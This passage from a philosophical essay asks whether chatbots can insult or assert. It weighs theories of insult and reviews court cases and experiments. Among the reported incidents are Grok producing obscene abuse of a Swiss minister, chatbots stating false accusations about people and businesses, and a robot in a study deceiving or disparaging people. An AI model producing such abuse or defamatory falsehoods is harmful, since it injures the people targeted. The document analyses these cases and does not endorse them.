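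The three conditions also distinguish chatbots from people less well than they seem to. A person's promise needs someone to hear it too, so the need for uptake doesn't separate the two. As for who decides what is correct, Tang and colleagues had a program flag replies that promised too much, and the model then rewrote them. Fenoglio can trace the program's authority to the people who set it up, but a junior examiner's authority also comes from other people. The remaining condition is accountability. Fines and dismissals fall on people and companies, not chatbots, but if Löhr is right, some commitments have no clear bearer, and it isn't enough to say that people must bear them.

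Fenoglio writes that "no behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion", and that this is by design. Such a criterion can be reasonable, since a spectator who judges every foul correctly still can't send a player off. But nobody appoints people as speakers the way they appoint referees. Children become speakers because adults start asking them for reasons and expecting answers, and adults do this in response to what the children can do. Behaviour therefore matters indirectly, even if it can't settle the question alone. An office that records its assistant's promises and sets out who may cancel them already has a small part of the kind of future institution Fenoglio doesn't rule out, though the assistant still has nothing to lose.

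### Speakers nobody holds to account

Small children are a difficulty for any view that makes accountability a condition of performing speech acts. A three-year-old can tell her grandmother that the cat is on the roof, and she can also tell her, "You smell." It seems natural to call the first remark an assertion and the second an insult. But nobody treats the child's word as binding, and if anyone has to apologise for the insult, it will probably be her parents.

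Almotahari replies that "assertion" has two senses. The everyday sense covers almost any statement, including a small child's. The technical sense covers only statements that pass on knowledge through the cooperation of equals, which small children can't yet do. This position is consistent, but it greatly limits the argument. People who say the chatbot claimed the museum opened at ten are using the everyday sense, so the argument doesn't show that they are wrong.

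Fenoglio could say instead that adults do hold children to account, a little at a time. They say "That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" and expect the child to remember. But this makes accountability a matter of degree, and users correct chatbots too. A better answer is that the child is learning to take a full part in conversation, and adults treat her as a speaker partly because of what she will become. But that answer doesn't cover a man with advanced dementia who calls his nurse a thief. Nobody will hold him to it now or later, yet she may well say that he insulted her.

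The man did once answer for what he said. If his past and the child's future both count, a speaker needn't be accountable at the moment of speaking. The man and the child are both human beings, and human beings normally answer for their words at some time in their lives. A critic can require that a performer belong to a species whose members normally do so. That would exclude chatbots and clarify what step 2 means by a performer. But the critic would then have to explain why a speaker who can't answer for her words today should count as a performer because other members of her species can.

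## What makes words an insult

If a man with advanced dementia can insult his nurse, insulting someone requires less than promising does. According to step 2 of the charge, it still requires a certain kind of performer. Austin made a similar but broader claim when he wrote that "Actions can only be performed by persons". He did so in passing, while explaining why formulas such as "I promise" contain the word "I", and didn't argue for the claim. Theories of insult are more useful because each implies something about what an insulter must be like.

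Three chatbot replies can serve as test cases for the theories. A user politely asks a chatbot to check a cover letter, and it answers, "You are worthless." Another user asks for a roast, and the chatbot writes that his band has had more names than listeners. A third asks for an English translation of a page from a foreign novel, and the translation includes a slur that one character shouts at a neighbour.

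### Why "I insult you" fails

Austin thought that anyone who heard "I insult you" would understand what the speaker was trying to do but still refuse to go along with it. He sensed "some bar" against people ever accepting the formula, but left open what it was. "I apologise" works, probably because apologising is largely a matter of admitting fault, which the speaker does by saying it. An insult has to disparage someone, and a speaker who only says "I insult you" hasn't said anything bad about anyone.

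Austin had heard of an exception. In the heyday of student duelling in Germany, the members of one club would march past the members of another, and each would politely say to his chosen opponent, "Beleidigung", which Austin translates as "I insult you". The student could do this without contempt or a rude word, but he had to belong to a duelling club and presumably be ready to fight, so a machine that printed "Beleidigung" would have insulted nobody. Here the procedure determines who can perform it, as step 2 requires. But ordinary insults follow no such procedure, and a person doesn't need to belong to a group to insult a driver by calling him an idiot.

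Jerome Neu thinks insults are ambiguous because they have no set formula, according to *When You Can't Say Something Nice…*, The New York Sun's review of his book on insults. A person can receive an insult without taking offence, or take offence where the speaker intended none. Austin's example is "You were cowardly", which may be a reprimand or an insult. Neu also connects insults with status, since whoever delivers one asserts or assumes dominance over the target. But words can put someone down without raising the speaker's status, as when a man who considers himself a failure calls his brother one too. A chatbot might therefore be able to insult someone even if, as a critic could argue, it has no status of its own to assert.

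### From the insulter's wishes to the hearer's judgement

*What Counts as an Insult?* (2018) distinguishes five things that might make a remark an insult: the meaning of the words, the insulter's intention or attitude, the standards of the person addressed, the kind of speech act, and the standards of the relevant social group. Theories based on the insulter's intention or attitude give the most support to the charge that it is a category mistake to say a language model insults someone.

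The most demanding of these comes from Berkovski, in *A Contextualist Analysis of Insults*. On this view, someone who insults a person wants others to shun that person, and tries to persuade them to do so by working on their emotions. A chatbot that wanted nothing could not insult anyone. But the theory also has trouble with human insults. A manager who tells an employee "You are worthless" in private isn't trying to persuade anyone else to shun him. Taken strictly, the theory implies that the manager hasn't insulted the employee, which seems wrong.

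Jonathan Culpeper, one of the two linguists who had ChatGPT continue arguments over parking, focuses on how people react to behaviour. In Lancaster University's *Definitions of Impoliteness*, he defines impoliteness as a negative attitude towards behaviour in a particular context, which arises when the behaviour conflicts with what people expect, want or think right. Shouting and swearing at an elderly person in a quiet cul-de-sac may strike people as extremely impolite, while the same behaviour in a football crowd may not. The definition doesn't require an intention. Culpeper points out that nobody has direct access to other people's thoughts, though research shows that people find a remark worse if they think it was deliberate. The lack of an intention might therefore make the reply "You are worthless" less offensive, but by this definition it would still be impolite.

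In 2005, Culpeper defined impoliteness as behaviour in which the speaker deliberately attacks someone's face (roughly, the self-image a person wants others to respect), or which the hearer takes for a deliberate attack. "You are worthless" from a chatbot would then be impolite to a user who thinks that chatbots have intentions, but not to one who agrees with Aytekin that they have none. Terkourafi, another linguist, calls a remark that threatens the hearer's face rude if he recognises an intention behind it, and merely impolite if he doesn't attribute one.

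Since Culpeper's later definition requires so little of the speaker, he can call a chatbot's words impolite without taking a side on whether doing so is a category mistake. He and Tantucci do this in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, where they explain that "ChatGPT expresses impoliteness" is shorthand for what its text expresses and doesn't attribute agency to ChatGPT. But impoliteness is broader than insult, since people can be impolite by jumping a queue. And if insult depended on the hearer alone, any correction of a touchy user's spelling would be an insult if he took it as one.

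*What Counts as an Insult?* avoids this problem by appealing to a group's standards. It holds that an act is an insult if, by the standards of the relevant group at the time, it is demeaning when addressed to that person. Hurting someone's feelings is not enough to make an act an insult, and a well-meant act can still be one. "You are worthless" is demeaning by the standards of most English speakers. However, the definition is about acts, so a critic who thinks that chatbots perform none can accept it and still reject "the chatbot insulted him". Standards also change. If nearly everyone came to share the critics' view and stopped minding what chatbots wrote, the words might no longer be demeaning. The sentence would then be false because attitudes had changed, whereas the fault in "The number two is blue" doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

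The philosopher Helen Daly's definition is harder to classify. *On Insults* (Daly 2018) says that an insult expresses "a lack of due regard". It may be intended or unintended, an act or an omission, and it may or may not cause offence. Suppose a groom thanks everyone who helped with the wedding except the bride's stepmother, who did most of the work. He may have insulted her even if he simply forgot, and even if she is too good-natured to mind. Daly thinks insults by omission suggest an extension of Grice's theory of how hearers work out what a speaker implies, presumably because the stepmother has to draw her conclusion from what the groom left out. A chatbot can leave things out too. A novelist who asks one for a list of her country's best living novelists, and isn't on it, may feel much as the stepmother does.

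Matusz (2015), in *A Cognitive Study of Insults*, doubts that insults share a fixed set of requirements. Using scenes from English-language films, Matusz treats the usual conditions for insulting someone as features of typical insults. Less typical ones, such as banter, insults to oneself and insults to people who aren't there, can lack some of these features. If this is right, a chatbot's abuse might still be an insult, though an untypical one, even if the chatbot has no intention to insult. Anyone who claims that chatbots can't insult people would have to show that at least one condition is necessary for every insult and that chatbots can't meet it.

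### Where the offence in a slur comes from

Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, holds that derogating is something people do with words, not something words do by themselves, which is very close to step 2. A slur picks out the same group as a neutral word does, but a speaker who uses it as a weapon also expresses contempt for the group's members as lesser people. The word can still seem insulting by itself, because some people object to a slur whoever says it and for whatever reason.

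Jeshion describes contempt as a standing way of looking down on people, with no particular feeling attached, unlike the felt contempt that Aytekin requires. It can appear as pity, amusement or indifference, and someone can have it without knowing. So a critic can't conclude that a chatbot lacks contempt merely because it feels nothing while it writes. But Jeshion does class contempt as an emotion, so a critic can still argue that something with no emotional life can't look down on anyone.

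According to other theories, the offence comes from the word itself. Anderson and Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs offend because saying them is banned, and anyone who says one breaks the ban. Una Stojnić and Lepore now trace the offence to associations triggered by a slur's sound or spelling. In one of their cases, a professor at the University of Southern California was explaining in a 2020 lecture that languages use different words to fill pauses, and he said a Mandarin one that sounds like an English racial slur. He apparently had no idea how it might affect anyone, but a group of students said that it had caused them pain. If the sound alone can cause pain, it makes little difference whether a bigot, a parrot or a chatbot produces it.

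Jeshion replies that derogating people is different from offending them. In Jeshion's example, two friends despise gay men, and one of them calls a man a homophobic slur to his face. The man barely knows English, has never heard the word and will never meet anyone else who associates anything with it. He never takes offence, but the speaker has still derogated him. The Mandarin lecture is the opposite case, since it caused offence although the professor derogated nobody. Jeshion accepts that breaking a ban on a word can offend people, but denies that this explains derogation.

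This distinction helps the charge because it lets a critic such as Aytekin explain why a chatbot's slur upsets readers without supposing that the chatbot derogated them. The explanation is less convincing if a chatbot keeps using the same slur for the same group across conversations without being asked. A person who did that would be showing contempt in Jeshion's sense, whatever they felt.

### Verdicts on the three replies

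The table applies each theory to the three replies. Two of the theories cover only slurs, and Culpeper's covers impoliteness in general.

| What the theory looks for | "You are worthless" | The roast the user asked for | The slur in the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wish that others shun the target (Berkovski) | Not an insult, unless the chatbot has such a wish and an audience | Not an insult | Not an insult |
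| A lack of due regard (Daly) | An insult, if a chatbot's words can express this | Usually not an insult | Not an insult, if the translation is accurate |
| The group's standard (*What Counts as an Insult?*) | An insult, if the reply counts as an act | Usually not an insult | Usually not an insult |
| The hearer's judgement (Lancaster University) | Impolite to most users | Impolite only if the user thinks it goes too far | Depends on the reader |
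| The speaker's contempt (Jeshion) | Not covered | Not covered | Derogates nobody, but may offend |
| A ban on the word (Anderson and Lepore) | Not covered | Not covered | Offends people who uphold the ban |

Only the verdicts on "You are worthless" depend much on what kind of thing is speaking. In the other two cases, a human comedian or translator would get nearly the same verdicts as the chatbot.

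The comedian is excused because of how roasts work. *Roasting Ethics* (2020) proposes that a successful roast draws attention to a joke's form rather than its content. The user enjoys the neat comparison between names and listeners and doesn't dwell on the empty rooms. When this fails, the roast becomes disagreeable. Suppose the user mentioned his divorce an hour earlier, while asking about something else, and the chatbot then jokes about it. He asked for a roast, but he probably didn't agree to this joke, and it may deserve the same verdicts as "You are worthless".

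The translator's defence is the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. In *The Moral and Linguistic Contours of Insults*, Okapal (2024) gives the examples "Jim went to Paris", which uses the name to refer to a person, and "'Jim' has three letters", which is about the name. Similarly, the character in the novel uses the slur against his neighbour, and the translation only reports what he shouted. The defence would not cover a mistranslation in which the chatbot replaced the novelist's ordinary word for the neighbour's nationality with a slur, because the slur would then come from the translation and not from the character. Jeshion's account is about speakers who fully understand the slur they use, so it would probably clear a human translator who found the word in an old dictionary and took it for a neutral term. By the group's standard, that translator may still have insulted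 people.

### Insults that nobody intended

If Daly is right that insults can be unintended, Aytekin's argument from missing intention fails, even if language models have no intentions. The groom who forgot the stepmother did not intend to offend her, but if he says so, he is excusing the insult more than denying it.

A critic can try to repair the argument by saying that accidental insults are by-products of things people do on purpose. The groom, for example, did mean to make a speech. On this view, if a chatbot does nothing on purpose, it can't insult anyone even by accident. But some insults don't seem to involve doing anything on purpose. A man who sleeps through his best friend's wedding may insult him while doing nothing.

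The friend is hurt because the man would have set an alarm if he had cared more. The critic might therefore do better to reply that even an unintended insult comes from someone capable of regard. A cash machine that keeps a customer's card hasn't shown her too little regard, because it can't have regard for anyone. Similarly, a stone can't see, but nobody calls it blind, because blindness is the lack of sight in something that might have had it. A chatbot, too, might have no regard for its users and still not *lack* it. This gives the wrong-kind reading the account it needed of where the concept of insult belongs. People use the concept to keep track of how much they matter to one another, and if the critic is right, someone who applies it to a chatbot is looking for disregard in something that could never have had regard for them.

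The comparison with a cash machine is not quite fair to chatbots, because a chatbot will often soften its comments on a user's cover letter if he mentions that he has just lost his job. Daly thinks unintended insults deserve special attention because understanding them better may help people avoid them. Chatbots can get better at avoiding them too. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2024 test by Strachan and colleagues in which AI did poorly at detecting unintentional insults because it avoided strong claims about what speakers had intended. Further training might correct that weakness, whereas a cash machine can't learn to avoid insults. A critic can answer that adjusting one's words to someone isn't the same as caring about him. That may be true, but the question then becomes what regard is. If it is an inner attitude, people would have to investigate whether a chatbot has it, and if it is partly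 a standing among people, the argument depends on whether chatbots could ever acquire that standing.

A second difficulty is what it means to *express* a lack of regard. A yawn expresses boredom by revealing it, so it doesn't express boredom if the person is only short of sleep. The word "sorry" expresses regret by convention, even when the speaker feels none. The groom's omission is like the yawn, because it insults the stepmother only by revealing how little he thought of her. "You are worthless" is more like "sorry", because it expresses a lack of regard by convention. For the same reason, the debater who calls an opponent a fool purely as a tactic still insults him. If a chatbot's words have their ordinary meanings, "You are worthless" also expresses a lack of regard when a chatbot says it.

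The reply about regard works better against some complaints than others. It gives the novelist good reason to think that the chatbot didn't insult her by leaving her off its list, since the omission can't reveal disregard if the chatbot had none. It works less well against the user who read "You are worthless". The critic can still point out that the debater has regard for other people and chose not to show it, whereas a chatbot may have no regard to withhold. But then the critic must explain why an insult that doesn't depend on the debater's real attitude should depend on his ability to have one.

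Organisations raise a similar question. Bishop (2024), in *Adding Insult to Injury*, asks whether censorship is insulting, for example when a government bans speech for fear that it will spread prejudice. The question makes sense even though a government has no feelings, because a critic can say that the officials behind the ban have too little regard for the public. On that reasoning, a company that knows its chatbot calls people worthless and leaves it running may be insulting its users by omission, even if the chatbot can't insult anyone. Users would then have a real grievance about the company's neglect rather than about the sentence on the screen.

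### Insulting a model

Whether people can insult a language model is a separate question. "Clanker" began as a name for battle droids in a 2005 Star Wars video game. Prospect's *Is it okay to say clanker?* (2025) describes how it became a popular term of abuse for chatbots and delivery robots, and how Ruben Gallego, a US senator, used it to promote a bill to help callers reach a human being. Prospect suggests that the word, like most slurs, has more to do with the speaker than with the target. The target's lack of feelings doesn't settle whether it can be insulted, because on Jeshion's view a speaker can derogate someone who will never take offence. It matters more whether a model is due any regard, and whether "clanker" can treat it as a lesser person if nobody takes it for a person. Matusz counts insults to non-human wrongdoers as atypical, so "clanker" could be an insult without being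 a typical one. Some "clanker" jokes also copy the format and tone of racist memes, so they may be insulting humans. Deciding whether models can be insulted won't decide whether they can insult people, since a visitor who calls a newborn baby ugly may well have insulted it, even though the baby can't insult anyone.

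## How courts and ordinary people treat insults from chatbots

In 2026, prosecutors in Bern began to investigate whether anyone had committed a crime when Grok produced obscene abuse of a Swiss minister. A user had asked for the abuse, and it appeared on a company's network. The case is close to the example at issue in the debate over whether a chatbot can insult someone.

### The roast of Karin Keller-Sutter

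On 10 March, a user of the social network X asked Grok in German to "roast" the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. The user called her "my favourite chick" and wanted crude street language, according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026). Grok responded with expletives about the minister and her work. Hirt and Luthi's *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post*, published by Reuters, reports that Grok then offered something more extreme or a different target. By 12 March the user had deleted the chat and the post.

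Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult. The Next Web dates it to 20 March, but a spokesman for the prosecutors gave 24 March in Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok’s Sexist Outburst* (2026). The complaint was against "persons unknown" because the minister's office knew the user only by a screen name. She also asked the prosecutors to consider whether those responsible at X had made Grok available knowing, or even intending, that others could use it to commit crimes, and whether they had breached a duty of care.

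The user told the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger that it had been a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* describes him as a pensioner. Bern prosecutors then opened an investigation for insult and defamation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*, and Keller-Sutter's spokesperson said the prosecutors would decide its direction. A week after news of the investigation, Keller-Sutter called the case "of criminal relevance" in her first public comments on it, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister fights for ‘decency’ against Grok*. Neither report names a suspect.

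The user is the obvious person to hold responsible. Monika Simmler, a professor of criminal law at the University of St Gallen, sees a good chance of prosecuting people who write such prompts, even if they later delete the posts, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister sues ‘misogynistic’ Grok*. This fits Aytekin's idea that a malicious user can use a chatbot as a tool to insult someone. In this case, the user chose the minister and the vulgar tone, but Grok generated the wording.

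The reports also differ on how the post reached X. Swissinfo writes that he shared it after Grok generated it, whereas The Next Web describes it as appearing on the minister's feed. If he read the abuse and then shared it, he insulted her with words he hadn't written, as if he had sent a card with a rude verse printed inside. If Grok's reply went straight onto the network, he asked for an insult without knowing what it would be.

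If he only wanted to see what the program could do, as he says, he may not have wanted to offend anybody. If an insult requires that wish, then perhaps nobody insulted the minister. But Swiss criminal law requires less than a wish to offend. A person who thinks a result possible and accepts it has acted intentionally, so prosecutors could argue that he accepted the insult, whatever else he hoped to learn.

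Grok offered to go further without being asked, which doesn't fit the comparison with a tool very well. But chatbots often end a reply by offering to do more, so the offer doesn't show that Grok had anything against the minister.

Hirt and Luthi explain that under Swiss law a person responsible for a publication who intentionally fails to stop offensive material can face up to three years in prison or a fine. People at X could be guilty of this offence without having insulted anyone, since prosecutors wouldn't have to show that they had said anything about the minister.

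World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* lists the AI alongside the user and the platform as possibly liable, but a complaint against unknown persons leaves Grok out. Leaving it out gives little support to the view that it's a category mistake to say Grok insulted someone, because the law is about whom it makes sense to punish. Swiss law doesn't prosecute children under ten either, and a nine-year-old can certainly insult a teacher.

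### A Turkish order against the words

In July 2025, a court in Ankara ordered a block on some of Grok's content to protect public order, and the city's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. Grok had answered users with remarks that Turkish authorities considered insulting to President Erdoğan, to Atatürk, the founder of the republic, and to religious values. The authorities acted at about the time of the instructions that xAI later blamed for Grok's abusive posts.

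Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. But a court can find a post insulting and block it without deciding who insulted the president, just as the police can take down an anonymous poster. The order therefore concerned only the words and treated nobody as the speaker, so Aytekin could accept it without changing the argument.

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher on free speech at Vanderbilt University, told Swissinfo that India's government confronted Google after the company's AI model suggested that some experts considered Prime Minister Modi's policies "fascist". India could complain to Google without thinking that anyone there had called Modi a fascist.

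### Making a chatbot's words one's own

German courts have gone further and treated what a chatbot writes as its operator's own statement. On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that it said depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that denies receiving any state money. In September, LG Hamburg (2025), the regional court in Hamburg, issued a preliminary injunction against repeating the claim, with fines of up to €250,000. The published order omits the defendant's name, but Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* identifies it as xAI. The company had a chance to show that the claim was true but submitted nothing, so the court treated the claim as false for the purposes of the order.

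The court saw no reason to decide differently just because an AI had written the post. It thought X users would take the post as a statement of fact, especially because the AI's output includes the claim that its statements are based on facts. The company ran the account and was responsible for what appeared there. In any case, it had made the statements its own by presenting them on the account.

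The court treated the operator as the speaker, at least for legal purposes, but it also described the AI as making statements and pointing things out. A critic can dismiss this as loose wording, since the order doesn't depend on it. People can make words their own even if nobody has said them before. A poet who draws words out of a hat and publishes them as a poem is responsible for the poem, although no one else has said anything.

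A case in Munich tested something close to the reflection premise. When someone typed a publishing house's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google then showed an "AI Overview", a summary written by a language model, above the ordinary results. The summary began with "Yes", followed by accusations that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and changed its name to avoid detection. Google argued that these were not its own "assertions", because its search engine only displays other people's information automatically.

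LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, compared the overview with the pages it linked to and rejected this defence. The overview had its own wording and structure and included advice for readers. More importantly, it connected the publisher with a dubious business, which none of the linked pages did. The first source listed, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher or its subsidiary. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, since only Google could influence the AI and the algorithms behind it.

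Four days later, a Berlin court reached a different result about AI Overviews that pointed shoppers to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that these texts mostly matched the search results below them and that each statement linked to its source. The court found that Google had not used the perfume maker's trademarks in its own commercial communication. The rulings don't conflict, because trademark law and defamation law apply different tests. But both courts compared the text with its sources to decide whether it merely reflected them, and neither tried to decide this for all AI-generated text by asking how language models work.

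The Munich judges also had a practical reason for their decision. If Google weren't liable for the overview, the publisher would have nobody to sue over the accusations that Google's AI had added, because the owners of the linked pages had never made them. That is a good reason to hold Google responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone at Google accused the publisher of anything. Presumably nobody there had read the text before it appeared.

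The court followed Germany's constitutional court in holding that a statement means what an unbiased and reasonable audience would take it to mean, whatever the speaker intended, so it didn't need to find an intention. Austin similarly thought that a judge should be able to tell from what was said which act a speaker had performed. The injunction didn't require fault either. A German civil court can therefore stop a company from spreading a chatbot's defamatory words without deciding whether the chatbot, or anyone else, meant them. The Swiss prosecutors can't leave that question open, because insult is a crime in Switzerland only if someone acted intentionally.

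Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes the Munich court's reasoning as a finding of "authorship rather than retrieval" and sees several German courts reaching the same conclusion. But Vetrugno also writes that a company now "owns what that system says", which makes the system the speaker and the company responsible for what it says. The court needed only the claim that the company is responsible. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal.

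### When a company blames its chatbot

Some companies have tried the opposite defence, that the chatbot is responsible for what it says. Air Canada suggested in 2024 that its chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

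In May 2026, a German beauty clinic also failed to avoid responsibility for its chatbot, which had wrongly described the clinic's two managing doctors as specialists. The appeal court in Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the ruling is not final, since the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

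The court understandably thought the clinic was in control of the chatbot. The consumer association that sued, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published the judgment. According to it, the clinic had the chatbot switched off and then changed after the association's first warning. The chatbot got a new instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, a filter removed the word from its replies, and the false claims stopped.

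These rulings don't show that a chatbot says nothing, though critics of chatbot talk may welcome them because the judges refused to let a company avoid responsibility by blaming its software. A shop is responsible for what its sales staff tell customers, and the staff are certainly speakers. The airline and the clinic would still have lost if courts treated chatbots exactly like employees.

### A false accusation with no speaker

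Mark Walters, a talk-radio host in the United States, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's summary of a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary, which a journalist named Riehl had requested, falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes a brief in which Walters treated the company as the speaker and called it "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip". He argued that a gossip can't escape blame by first admitting that the story may not be true.

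In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds listed in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Georgia law requires that people could reasonably understand a defamatory statement as describing "actual facts", and the first ground was that nobody in Riehl's position could have taken ChatGPT's answer that way. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that chatbots make things up. He also knew that this version of ChatGPT had no information from after the lawsuit began, and within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

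The judge added that Walters would have lost anyway. As a public figure, he had to prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. According to *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025), he could not meet that standard. Because the test concerned what OpenAI knew, the court did not have to consider what ChatGPT believed.

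Under the ruling, nobody defamed Walters, although a false and damaging sentence about him appeared on Riehl's screen. The judge's first ground depends on what the listener could reasonably believe, whatever produced the story, so it would also protect a human storyteller whose only listener knew that he invented things. That ground therefore doesn't support the charge of a category mistake, even though the ruling treats ChatGPT's sentence as something less than an accusation.

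The judges in Hamburg and Georgia came to opposite conclusions about whether readers take a chatbot's statements as fact, but the reader in Georgia was one well-informed journalist in a private chat, while the readers in Hamburg were the German-speaking public on X. The Georgia reasoning would also be hard to extend to Keller-Sutter's case. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes gives people a reason to doubt that someone embezzled money, but it does little to make a string of obscenities less insulting, because obscenities can degrade a person without making any claim that readers might doubt.

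### How reporters describe it

Outside the courts, people more readily name the chatbot. Bloomberg reports that Keller-Sutter complained "after being insulted with vulgar and sexist speech by Grok". Swissinfo's headline describes her as suing Grok, and The Next Web's headline calls Grok "the target", although both articles explain that her complaint was against persons unknown. Hirt and Luthi more carefully describe an obscene post that Grok created and a user published.

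Unlike Bloomberg's sentence, the headlines are wrong about the law. Bloomberg's sentence is ordinary news writing, and an editor evidently found it acceptable. Like the linguistic tests, this is evidence, though modest, that "Grok insulted the minister" doesn't sound defective the way "The number two is blue" does.

The inferences people draw also help to show which sense of "insulted" they are using. The minister's spokesperson wanted to hold "the perpetrators" accountable, and the minister's complaint concerned the user and X. In these reports, she doesn't ask Grok for an apology or wonder what it had against her. Perhaps reporters who say that Grok insulted her mean only that its words were abusive and about her. The evidence is thin, though, because someone who thought that Grok had insulted her in the full sense might also see no point in reporting Grok to the police.

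### Experiments on lying, taunts and blame

Experiments can separate these possibilities better, because researchers can describe the same act to different people and change only who or what performs it. Markus Kneer did this with lying in *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021). Some participants read about a person who set out to deceive someone, and others read about a robot that did the same. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot had lied as that the person had. They also judged that the robot intended to deceive, and blamed it about as much as the person.

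This result is awkward for the anomaly reading. Lying is a communicative act, and on the usual view it requires an intention to deceive. If talk of a lying robot were absurd in the same way as talk of a blue number, participants should have balked at the question, or at least treated the robot very differently. A critic can answer that they were playing along with a story, as readers of a fairy tale accept a talking pot, that the robot isn't a chatbot, and that the story itself supplied the robot's aims. Both the appeal to fiction and the doubts about this particular robot are fair, but people can still easily imagine a machine that lies, and they can't imagine a blue number.

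A poll is a reasonable way to find out whether a sentence strikes English speakers as nonsense, because it measures their reactions to the sentence. But the experiment can't show that robots lie, because most people could believe that a machine has intentions and be wrong. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines think by taking a Gallup poll.

Aaron Roth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested how a robot's remarks affect people in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions in a Competitive Game* (2019). Forty people each played a strategy game 35 times against Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper encouraged some players and disparaged others with remarks such as "I have to say you are a terrible player". The players it disparaged chose their moves less rationally and thought worse of the robot than those it encouraged. Because the study compared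 criticism with praise, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the taunts rather than the praise.

One player disliked what the robot, Pepper, said but added, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it". Aytekin recommends much the same attitude to chatbots, but the remarks still bothered this player. Pepper may have insulted the player if insulting someone is an effect, like humiliating them. If it is a communicative act instead, the experiment shows only that remarks can hurt even when the hearer doubts that anyone meant them.

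Blame seems to depend on what people think about motives. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring for *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023). Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less likely to have a prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable. The courts in Hamburg and Munich, by contrast, refused to excuse a company because a machine had written the words.

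People might react differently to abuse than to discrimination in hiring, which can be insulting but isn't an insult. Comparing reactions to identical abuse from a person and from a chatbot would be more direct. Some survey evidence suggests that Americans hold chatbots to a stricter standard. According to Swissinfo, 61% of Americans said in 2024 that freedom of expression should cover insults to the US flag, but only a minority would let AI models produce material offensive to the flag or to their own religion. These people may think that a chatbot's insults are worse than a person's. Or they may think that free speech protects speakers and that a chatbot isn't one, which is close to the critics' view. The survey asked what AI models should be able to produce, so its results are consistent with both explanations.

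Bigman's participants are easier to interpret. They considered whether the algorithm had a prejudiced motive, judged that it probably had less of one than a person would, and were less angry as a result. People reason the same way when they decide how much a man meant by forgetting to thank someone in a speech. The participants treated the algorithm's motive as a question of fact, which fits the falsehood reading much better than the anomaly reading. If they had thought of an algorithm's motives as they think of a number's colour, they would have had no motive to assess.
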